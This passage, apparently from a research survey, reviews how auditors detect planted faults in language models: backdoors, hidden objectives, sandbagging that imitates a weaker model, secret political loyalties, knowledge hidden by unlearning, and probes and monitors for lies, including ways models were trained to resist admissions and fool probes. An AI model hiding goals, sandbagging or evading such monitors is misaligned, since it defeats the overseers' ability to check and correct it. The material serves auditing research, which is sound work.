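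Results for language models have so far required stronger assumptions. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that developers obfuscate every model before release, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. For language models, they also need a way to hide the trigger in ordinary text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and an auditor could refuse to approve an obfuscated model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses the same kind of obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. An efficient defence does exist for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

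Whether a defender can learn to recognise a backdoor's triggers therefore depends heavily on how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn that rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

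Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than chance. The result assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and finding these is often the hardest part. In another experiment, the defender instead used the weights to search for likely triggers and checked them against the model's behaviour. This method recovered rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but most attempts failed with ten strings.

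The undetectable constructions thus matter mainly to auditors who distrust the developer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the developer trained the model correctly with them. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training. This approach also works only if the client can specify the training procedure in advance, which rules out clients who hire a developer for its expertise.

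## Experiments on models with deliberately planted faults

The proofs about undetectable backdoors concern developers who use cryptography to hide a fault. Ordinary faults have no such protection. To learn how often audits find them, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is.

When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the audit was poor. Planting a fault gives researchers a known answer to check the audit against. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), for example, uses twenty copies of a model, each of which gives hints about one secret word but never writes it, so the auditor's guess can be checked against that word.

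Scoring rules still vary a good deal between studies, so their scores are not directly comparable. Some studies let the auditor make ten guesses and count one correct guess as a success. Others also penalise the auditor for reporting faults in models that have none planted, which requires including such models in the test.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of people look for it. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, favours whatever it expects a reward model to score highly. (A reward model is a second network that grades a language model's answers during training.)

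Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this objective. It first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others are not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must find the motive behind these behaviors, not just report one of them, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

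Three wins out of four are encouraging for audits in general, but they don't show that reading activations works, because anyone able to search the training data could find the invented paper, which describes the preferences in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work "crucially relied on training data access".

The same problem affects tools that seem to read only activations. A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so Anthropic researchers used AI agents instead in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford paper. An SAE's features and their labels come from its training text, so the successful SAE may have mainly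 given the agents an indirect way to search the fake documents.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, has 56 target models. The researchers made four versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for each of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is constant flattery, another is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

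The versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned to hide it. Half of the models trained on 3,000 chats in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 fictional evaluations of the model that described the behaviour. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that drew out admissions and trained the models to resist them. The milder treatment trained the models on transcripts with the admissions edited out. The harsher treatment, called KTO, also penalised the original admissions.

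The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 settings it could chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten candidate behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in each setting, so each setting's score comes from 896 audits.

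Three of the tools change how the auditor samples text from the target. Prefilling starts the target's reply with words the auditor chose. User sampling has the target write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any chat. Each also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once. Another setting supplied transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester. The last five tools were white-box: SAE features, the logit lens, Activation Oracles and two kinds of steering vector.

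| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder treatment, where the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, against 40.2% for chat alone. On chat-trained models with the same treatment, the tools changed the success rate by less than a point. With the harsher treatment, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on chat-trained ones. Activation Oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled admissions were the best of the five. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any group.

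Much of scaffolded prompting's lead also comes from the document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of their behaviours after the milder treatment and 82.6% after the harsher one. This is partly because of how the researchers planted the faults, since a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own odd behaviour is likely to write something similar when given raw text to continue. On chat-trained models with the harsher treatment, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The 58.0% is therefore probably higher than scaffolded prompting would achieve against a fault that no training document describes.

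The comparison between prompting and activations is also uneven. The oracle, SAE and logit lens tools had no settings and always returned results from the same 50 generic prompts, so the agent could not apply them to a reply it found suspicious. The scaffolded tools accepted hints and wrote new inputs to suit. No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers, which is unsurprising if none of the 50 prompts came from such a researcher. Scaffolded user sampling exposed that behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the target had to write the user's message, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the target treated users from other companies.

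Prompting did better than reading activations even though the researchers had trained the targets to resist prompts, including prefilled ones, and had not trained them to resist activation readers. An auditor may not be able to reproduce that result through a commercial API, because many APIs do not let a customer write part of the model's reply or omit the chat format. The chat-only setting resembles what most APIs offer.

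### From evidence to a correct answer

Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence that did not lead the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also gave each tool's output directly to a model and asked it for ten guesses without investigating. Tools that did well in that test often failed to help the agent.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it takes these choices away from the agent.

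A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents with Petri transcripts sent the target about a third as many test messages as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used the messages to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. They recognised the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but recognised the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering was worse because it made models report faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating those.

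Agents may fail to form the right hypothesis even when they have relevant evidence. One target wrote code that passed impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is closely related to the fault, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never tried an impossible test. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, which agents mistook for sycophancy.

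SAEs did help on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Agents using chat alone identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts, while those guided by SAE features about regulation and criticism of government succeeded in eight. Agents succeeded in 14 attempts with Activation Oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded tools.

AuditBench thus measures a tool together with the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve, so a ranking based on Haiku 4.5 may not hold for the best current models.

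### Activation Oracles on models that keep secrets

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for activation explainers, using three sets of models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Models in the first set give hints about a secret word. Those in the second have learned whether their user is male or female but deny knowing. Those in the third follow encoded instructions and never reveal them.

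For each model, the researchers collected activations while it gave a reply that didn't reveal what it was hiding, then asked the oracle a single direct question. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It recovered the encoded instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The earlier methods required researchers to hand-tune pipelines of up to four steps for each task.

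The oracle's advantage over prompting was smaller, as it matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. That method has the model write the user's message, starting from a phrase such as "The secret is". *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* reports very high success with prefilling methods on the user's gender and the encoded instructions, so the oracle probably lost on the instructions.

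In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the differences between the activations of six fine-tuned models and their originals. The fine-tuning mixed ordinary chat with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Most of the models behaved normally on other subjects. From innocuous prompts, the oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as an existing method that needed roughly 100 trial runs to set its steering strength.

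An oracle's failure to find a secret may be due more to the oracle than to the target. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the oracle for one Qwen model gave an empty answer 14% of the time.

### Natural language autoencoders without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model from the hidden-objective game to test whether an auditor could succeed without the model's training data. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, on general text that contained none of the documents about the Oxford paper. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game.

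Anthropic reports that the agent found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of runs with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed an oddity, such as chocolate in a recipe, and read the explanations for tokens across the reply, some of which described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the oddities.

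It is unclear how much of this came from the activations. The verbaliser, the half of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the target, so it had already been trained on the documents about the Oxford paper, although its later training text omitted them. Its description of the paper may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves interpret the result as drawing out the target's latent knowledge. An auditor can still use such a lead, and can start a verbaliser from a copy of any suspect model whose weights are available, but the lead is weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

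The researchers also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They extracted activations from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual oddities but not reward models. The researchers also revised the earlier grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which favours tools that supply it, though they checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and advises caution.

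The autoencoder raised the agent's success rate when the agent could search everything the target had trained on. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, search alone did well and the autoencoder was little help. Agents with less data did better because agents tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training. Those with data from the later stages mostly searched there, but the Oxford paper was in the pretraining text.

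### Why these results differ

AuditBench finds prompting well ahead of activation tools, while the other two studies find activation explainers competitive or better. The results differ partly because the auditors knew different things. Asking an oracle for the secret word is a fair test of whether the information can be extracted, but it assumes that there is a secret word. The AuditBench agent had to work out what to ask about, and it also received the oracle's answers to one standard question.

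The studies defined success differently too. To succeed on AuditBench, an agent only has to name a behaviour, and some behaviours appear in almost every reply. In the hidden-objective game, it has to name the motive behind many behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoder mainly helped agents connect oddities to a cause, and did not significantly increase the number of oddities they discovered. The results of the two studies therefore largely agree that auditors can find most behaviours through conversation.

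The agent in the hidden-objective game could also choose which reply to examine, but on AuditBench it could not. Separating these explanations would require running the same agent on the same targets, with scaffolded prompts in one condition and access to the activations of any reply in another. This is feasible because AuditBench's models and code are public.

### Withheld ability

Unlike the studies above, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured false accusations. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the input contained a password, which let the red team confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless quirks meant to arouse suspicion. An auditing team had to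 identify the two underperformers.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and apply probes for deception. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What it was | Verdict before fine-tuning | Verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks by imitating a smaller model | Missed | Caught |
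| Oak | Underperforms on hacking puzzles | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Sound; overuses double negatives | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Sound; switches languages while reasoning | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | Sound; a small model with useless extra layers | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

The auditors relied mainly on transcripts in the first phase and got one model out of five right. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match the small model's token probabilities, so its mistakes resembled those of a model that really was weak. Asked how many instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones once and answered 8. With the password, it answered 11. The auditors made the opposite error with Yew, whose poor scores looked suspicious because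 it appeared to be a much larger model than it was.

The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models across many tasks, and relying on them would have improved the verdicts somewhat. But they also raised false alarms. The red team had trained Baobab and Oak to use double negatives because it had seen these set off deception probes in other models. The auditors could not tell which signals to trust and mostly disregarded the probes, much as the AuditBench agents failed to use good evidence.

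The rules favoured the probes in one respect. The red team could optimise its models against the text-based methods it expected the auditors to use, but could not train them against detectors that read activations. A developer who wanted to defeat an activation audit could train against those detectors too.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It exposed Cedar during the game, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles. The method is better at removing underperformance than at detecting it, because it sometimes also improved the models without planted faults. Taylor and colleagues warn that two games with ten models and one auditing team are too few to estimate error rates.

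### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The best-known models with planted backdoors are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024, whose backdoors survived safety training. Anthropic then reported that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave, an early sign that an auditor might be able to detect a backdoor from activations without knowing its trigger.

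Harabor and colleagues later tried to switch off backdoors by steering with Anthropic's probe questions, but failed. This limits what an auditor can do with such a probe, but it does not contradict the detection result, which concerned different models. They had a practical reason to try. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and they all have weights that differ from the original model's, so an auditor could not identify a backdoor just by finding a difference.

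A narrower fault is harder to find by prompting. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Under narrow conditions, these models encourage extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician; otherwise they behave as ordinary assistants. The auditors used prefilling, raw text generation and an agent based on Petri, with five levels of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know whom the model favoured could hardly distinguish it from an unmodified one. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection remained low overall.

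Inspecting the training data worked better. It identified harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though false alarms increased as the share fell. The auditing methods that Lamerton and Roger tested were black-box, so it remains unclear whether an activation audit would have caught the loyalty. The experiment does show that a model with a serious fault can pass automated red teaming. It also shows the value of inspecting training data, an option that developers have but outside auditors usually lack.

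### Neurons and knowledge that unlearning left behind

Auditors can compare a fine-tuned model with its original without guessing the trigger. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in such pairs of models for three kinds of planted fault: backdoors; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They found that fine-tuning tends to reuse functions that neurons already had, so an auditor can more easily learn what a suspicious neuron does by studying it in the original model.

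Shone and Dunlap then examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

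That result required only token probabilities, so a grey-box auditor could obtain it. Reading the neurons also showed how the knowledge had become hidden. Some unlearning methods had in effect installed a backdoor that scrambled the model's internal computation when it read text about cybersecurity. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seem to have worked this way. With four other methods, the correct answer formed in the middle layers, and then neurons that are active on all text suppressed it near the output. These neurons fired at 3 to 50 times their usual strength, or hundreds of times with one method.

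The researchers confirmed parts of this account by intervening in the models. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Because so few neurons are unlikely to have held all those facts, the facts had probably survived elsewhere in the model. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations in a consistent direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

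Other methods can also recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. In 2024 Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts. The models' accuracy on other forgotten facts, which they could not have inferred from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which changed questions and strategic prompts revealed knowledge that standard tests had missed. A more imaginative red team can find this fault. Activations are more useful for explaining it, and a developer needs that explanation to judge whether a different unlearning method would work better.

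### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault usually comes from a small, uniform set of training examples, which may make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. The shift is readable in the first few tokens of random passages, and steering with it makes the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. A fault that emerged gradually from months of varied training might not produce this shift. Model comparison probably benefits most from this artefact, since it measures this kind of shift.

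Researchers can reduce the problem by diluting the fine-tuning data with ordinary chat, which made up 90% of the data for the models with secret words and for those that hid the user's gender. The Activation Oracles still worked on these models, though they scored only 21% on the secret word. Testing on varied models, as AuditBench does, is another safeguard. White-box tools helped on only one of its four groups of models, so a study that used only that group would have made the tools look much better.

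Planting can also make a fault harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it. A model that had decided to underperform might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it. But it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out its full ability, unlike a model that simply responds to a password. Tests on planted faults could therefore either understate or overstate how well auditors would find faults that weren't planted.

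Auditors in these experiments also have more information than real ones. The AuditBench agent was told that its target had a planted behaviour, and the researchers fixed the length of its investigation in advance. Someone auditing a commercial model does not know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking. An agent could also fail the test despite correctly reporting a quirk that the Llama model had before anyone planted anything.

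Tests are more realistic when they include clean models and use a developer's actual audit procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the clean models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and AuditBench suggests that such training makes a large difference to detection.

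## Experiments on unmodified models: lies, discrimination and resistance to internal changes

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what an audit should find. An unmodified model has no known fault, so they have to create their own standard for checking the audit's results. To study lying, they usually tell the model to lie about facts it otherwise gets right. To study discrimination, they compare its decisions across groups, or alter its activations and measure how much its decisions change.

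### Access, data and probe size

Goyal and colleagues measured how an audit's success depends on access to the model, the amount of data and the size of the auditor's probe, which stands in for computing power. They trained a probe 64 times at each combination of the three, with different data splits and starting weights. Each level of access includes the ones before it, starting at the output and moving back towards the input, so the "first" hidden layer in their results on lies is one of the last that the model computes.

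Two of their three tasks used small classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, not language models. In one, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here f(x) is the prediction and A marks the group. Across 1,650 classifiers, sending more queries or using a larger probe reduced the average error by up to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is calculated from outputs and the auditor's main problem is too few outputs. If an auditor compares approval rates of around 50% in two groups of 50 people each, the difference has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which falls to one point with 5,000 people in each group.

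In the other classifier task, a dishonest developer passed off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query. The substitute input was similar to the original and produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. A probe given only predictions did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 however much data it had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the query that later layers discard, so a mismatch is easier to detect there.

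The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant without matched confidence, the substitutes were inputs on which the model was nearly undecided, and the raw score alone was enough to detect the swaps almost perfectly.

### Lies in four language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. In the part used to train the probes, a user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The dataset includes only statements that the model gets right under neutral prompts. The researchers tested each probe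 on statements outside its training data.

These are the average AUROCs over the four models with the largest probe:

| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five layers further back | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

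Averaged over all amounts of data, that one hidden layer added 0.13. It helped most when data was scarce, and 100 transcripts with it gave a slightly better result (0.92) than 3,000 without it (0.90). Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression did about as well as the small neural networks in almost every case.

Scores differed considerably between models. With 3,000 transcripts, a small probe that received only the question and reply scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was the only model for which more data could make up for less access. The score on Mistral was 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and token probabilities, compared with 0.85 with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer.

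The experiment probably overstates the value of activations. The researchers ran each transcript through the model with its original system prompt to reproduce the activations. They did not give that prompt to the probe, but attention can carry information from the prompt into the activations of the reply. Some of the 0.13 may therefore come from detecting the order to deceive, a possibility Goyal and colleagues raise.

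The text-only probe was also a weak baseline. Its input was word counts compressed into 128 numbers, which gave it no information about word order or geography. One of the lies was that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A language model could recognise this as false from the text alone. On this dataset, that would usually be enough to detect a lie, because the tested model gets the same statements right under neutral prompts, so nearly every false answer is a lie.

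### New kinds of lie

An auditor usually won't know in advance how a model might lie, so Goyal and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to three other parts of Liars' Bench. In the first, the user states a harmful purpose and asks only whether the model knows the answer to a question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the second, the model chooses a different option for a similar user than it does under neutral conditions. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be, for example as selfish instead of supportive.

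With 3,000 training transcripts and access to all six layers, the AUROCs were:

| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Denying knowledge, compared only with honest denials | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| Choosing a different option | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| False self-description | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

These scores average 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training. Qwen's higher score of 0.87 seems to come mostly from telling "yes" apart from "I don't know". The score fell to 0.62 when every reply in the comparison denied knowledge, truthfully or not. For Llama and Mistral, the probes could not detect a dishonest choice of option. Token probabilities without any hidden layers did slightly better there, at 0.57 and 0.56.

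More training data did not help either. With access to all six layers, the probes' average score on new kinds of lie was 0.695 with 100 transcripts, 0.701 with 300 and 0.668 with 3,000. Their score on the original kind of lie kept rising, so they were apparently just learning more about that kind.

Kretschmar and colleagues had already found that detectors fail on some kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated, which is a more basic problem. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not blue" produce similar activations, so a probe may be detecting negation.

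One response is to train a separate probe for each kind of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested this on 16 kinds of deception, mostly using a single layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The probe designed for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of the 16 cases. Many probes worked well on hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that they partly detect something common to several kinds of deception. An auditor might do better running several varied probes than trying to pick the right one.

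### Probes compared with reading the transcript

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probes in 2025. They trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the harmless replies. With the threshold set on whole replies, the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies.

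Cooney and colleagues also compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. The models had to lie about trivia questions that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The first detector was Apollo's probe. The second applied a probe to the model's activation at its "yes" or "no" when it was asked whether it had just lied. The third, a grey-box detector, used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after its reply. The fourth was a text monitor, a language model that was given the conversation and any written reasoning but not the system prompt.

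The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. The two probes had median scores of 0.84 and 0.82, and the grey-box method 0.81. The text monitor scored highest or tied for highest on all but four models, often above 0.95. Activations were most useful on those four, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which write out their reasoning before answering. On these the text monitor scored between 0.52 and 0.60, and Apollo's probe between 0.74 and 0.84. The text monitor could presumably identify many of the replies as false, but without written reasoning it could rarely classify them as lies with near certainty, and the researchers counted only near-certain verdicts.

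Deeper access to the model did not always improve a detector. When Cooney and colleagues gave the grey-box method activations instead of token probabilities, its median score fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim had earlier compared white-box deception probes with black-box detectors, and Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as a weak advantage for the probes.

Prompts had induced all of these lies, for example through direct instructions, pressure or role-play. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide information, such as what they had learned about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. On these models, Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, the probe with the follow-up question from 0.81 to 0.65, and the grey-box method from 0.85 to 0.50. Apollo's probe did badly partly because its threshold, set on ordinary harmless replies, was poorly suited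 to these models. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so it gave lies somewhat higher scores. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other methods in an audit.

### Why lies are hard to label

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. It is usually easy to check that the statement is false, but not that the model believes it to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Smith and colleagues are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

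Behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, in which a model learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons or merely picked up a habit, and researchers can't tell which from the summaries alone. They can vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the reader seems to believe, but this takes much more work than labelling a transcript.

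Prompting a model to lie creates other ambiguities. Many studies put the model in a fictional scenario, where it may be playing a character without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere might be honest in that context.

Even careful labels contain errors. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's transcripts from the part of Liars' Bench where a lie consists of choosing a different option. The second model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The questions come from an existing test of hazardous knowledge, and perhaps a third of its answers are wrong or ambiguous. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects detection results, but bad labels may partly explain the low score of 0.49 that Goyal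 and colleagues' probe for Llama got on this kind of lie.

Asking the model about itself is unreliable. The unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions. For example, it said that it had a hidden objective.

Building test sets for lie detectors is also circular. To prove that a model holds a belief it denies, researchers need a way to expose the belief, and that is already a lie detector. Test sets therefore tend to contain lies that at least one method can detect. For their trained models, Cooney and colleagues kept only replies where the belief was visible in the written reasoning, which partly explains why the text monitor still scored 0.82 on them.

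An auditor of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can label statements as deceptive without determining what the agent believes. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts a statement as deceptive if the record of what the agent did shows that the statement materially misled the user about the task, the agent's actions or the results. It doesn't count failing at the task or relying on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to distrust. These labels are good enough for finding out whether an agent misleads its users, but they don't establish intent, so a probe trained on them would detect misleading reports and not necessarily lies.

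### Discrimination in decisions and in activations

To test a model for discrimination, an auditor can change the gender or race stated in otherwise identical cases and compare the decisions. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, make the change in the activations instead. They first build a vector for gender from sentences that describe people in stereotypical ways, weighting each sentence by how strongly the model itself associates it with one gender. Then they remove gender from the test cases and steer:

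$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

The gender vector is v, and v̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1. ρ measures how far the activation h already leans towards one gender, so subtracting ρv̂ moves h to a neutral point. The researchers vary λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and fit a straight line to the model's decisions. The slope is the sensitivity score, and a slope near zero means steering along v barely affects the decision.

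They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on criminal judgments, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. Most models showed little bias on admissions and medical questions by either method, so steering does not find discrimination on every task. The two methods gave different results on credit scoring. The table gives the bias in "bad credit" predictions, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

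| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Gender implied by first names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
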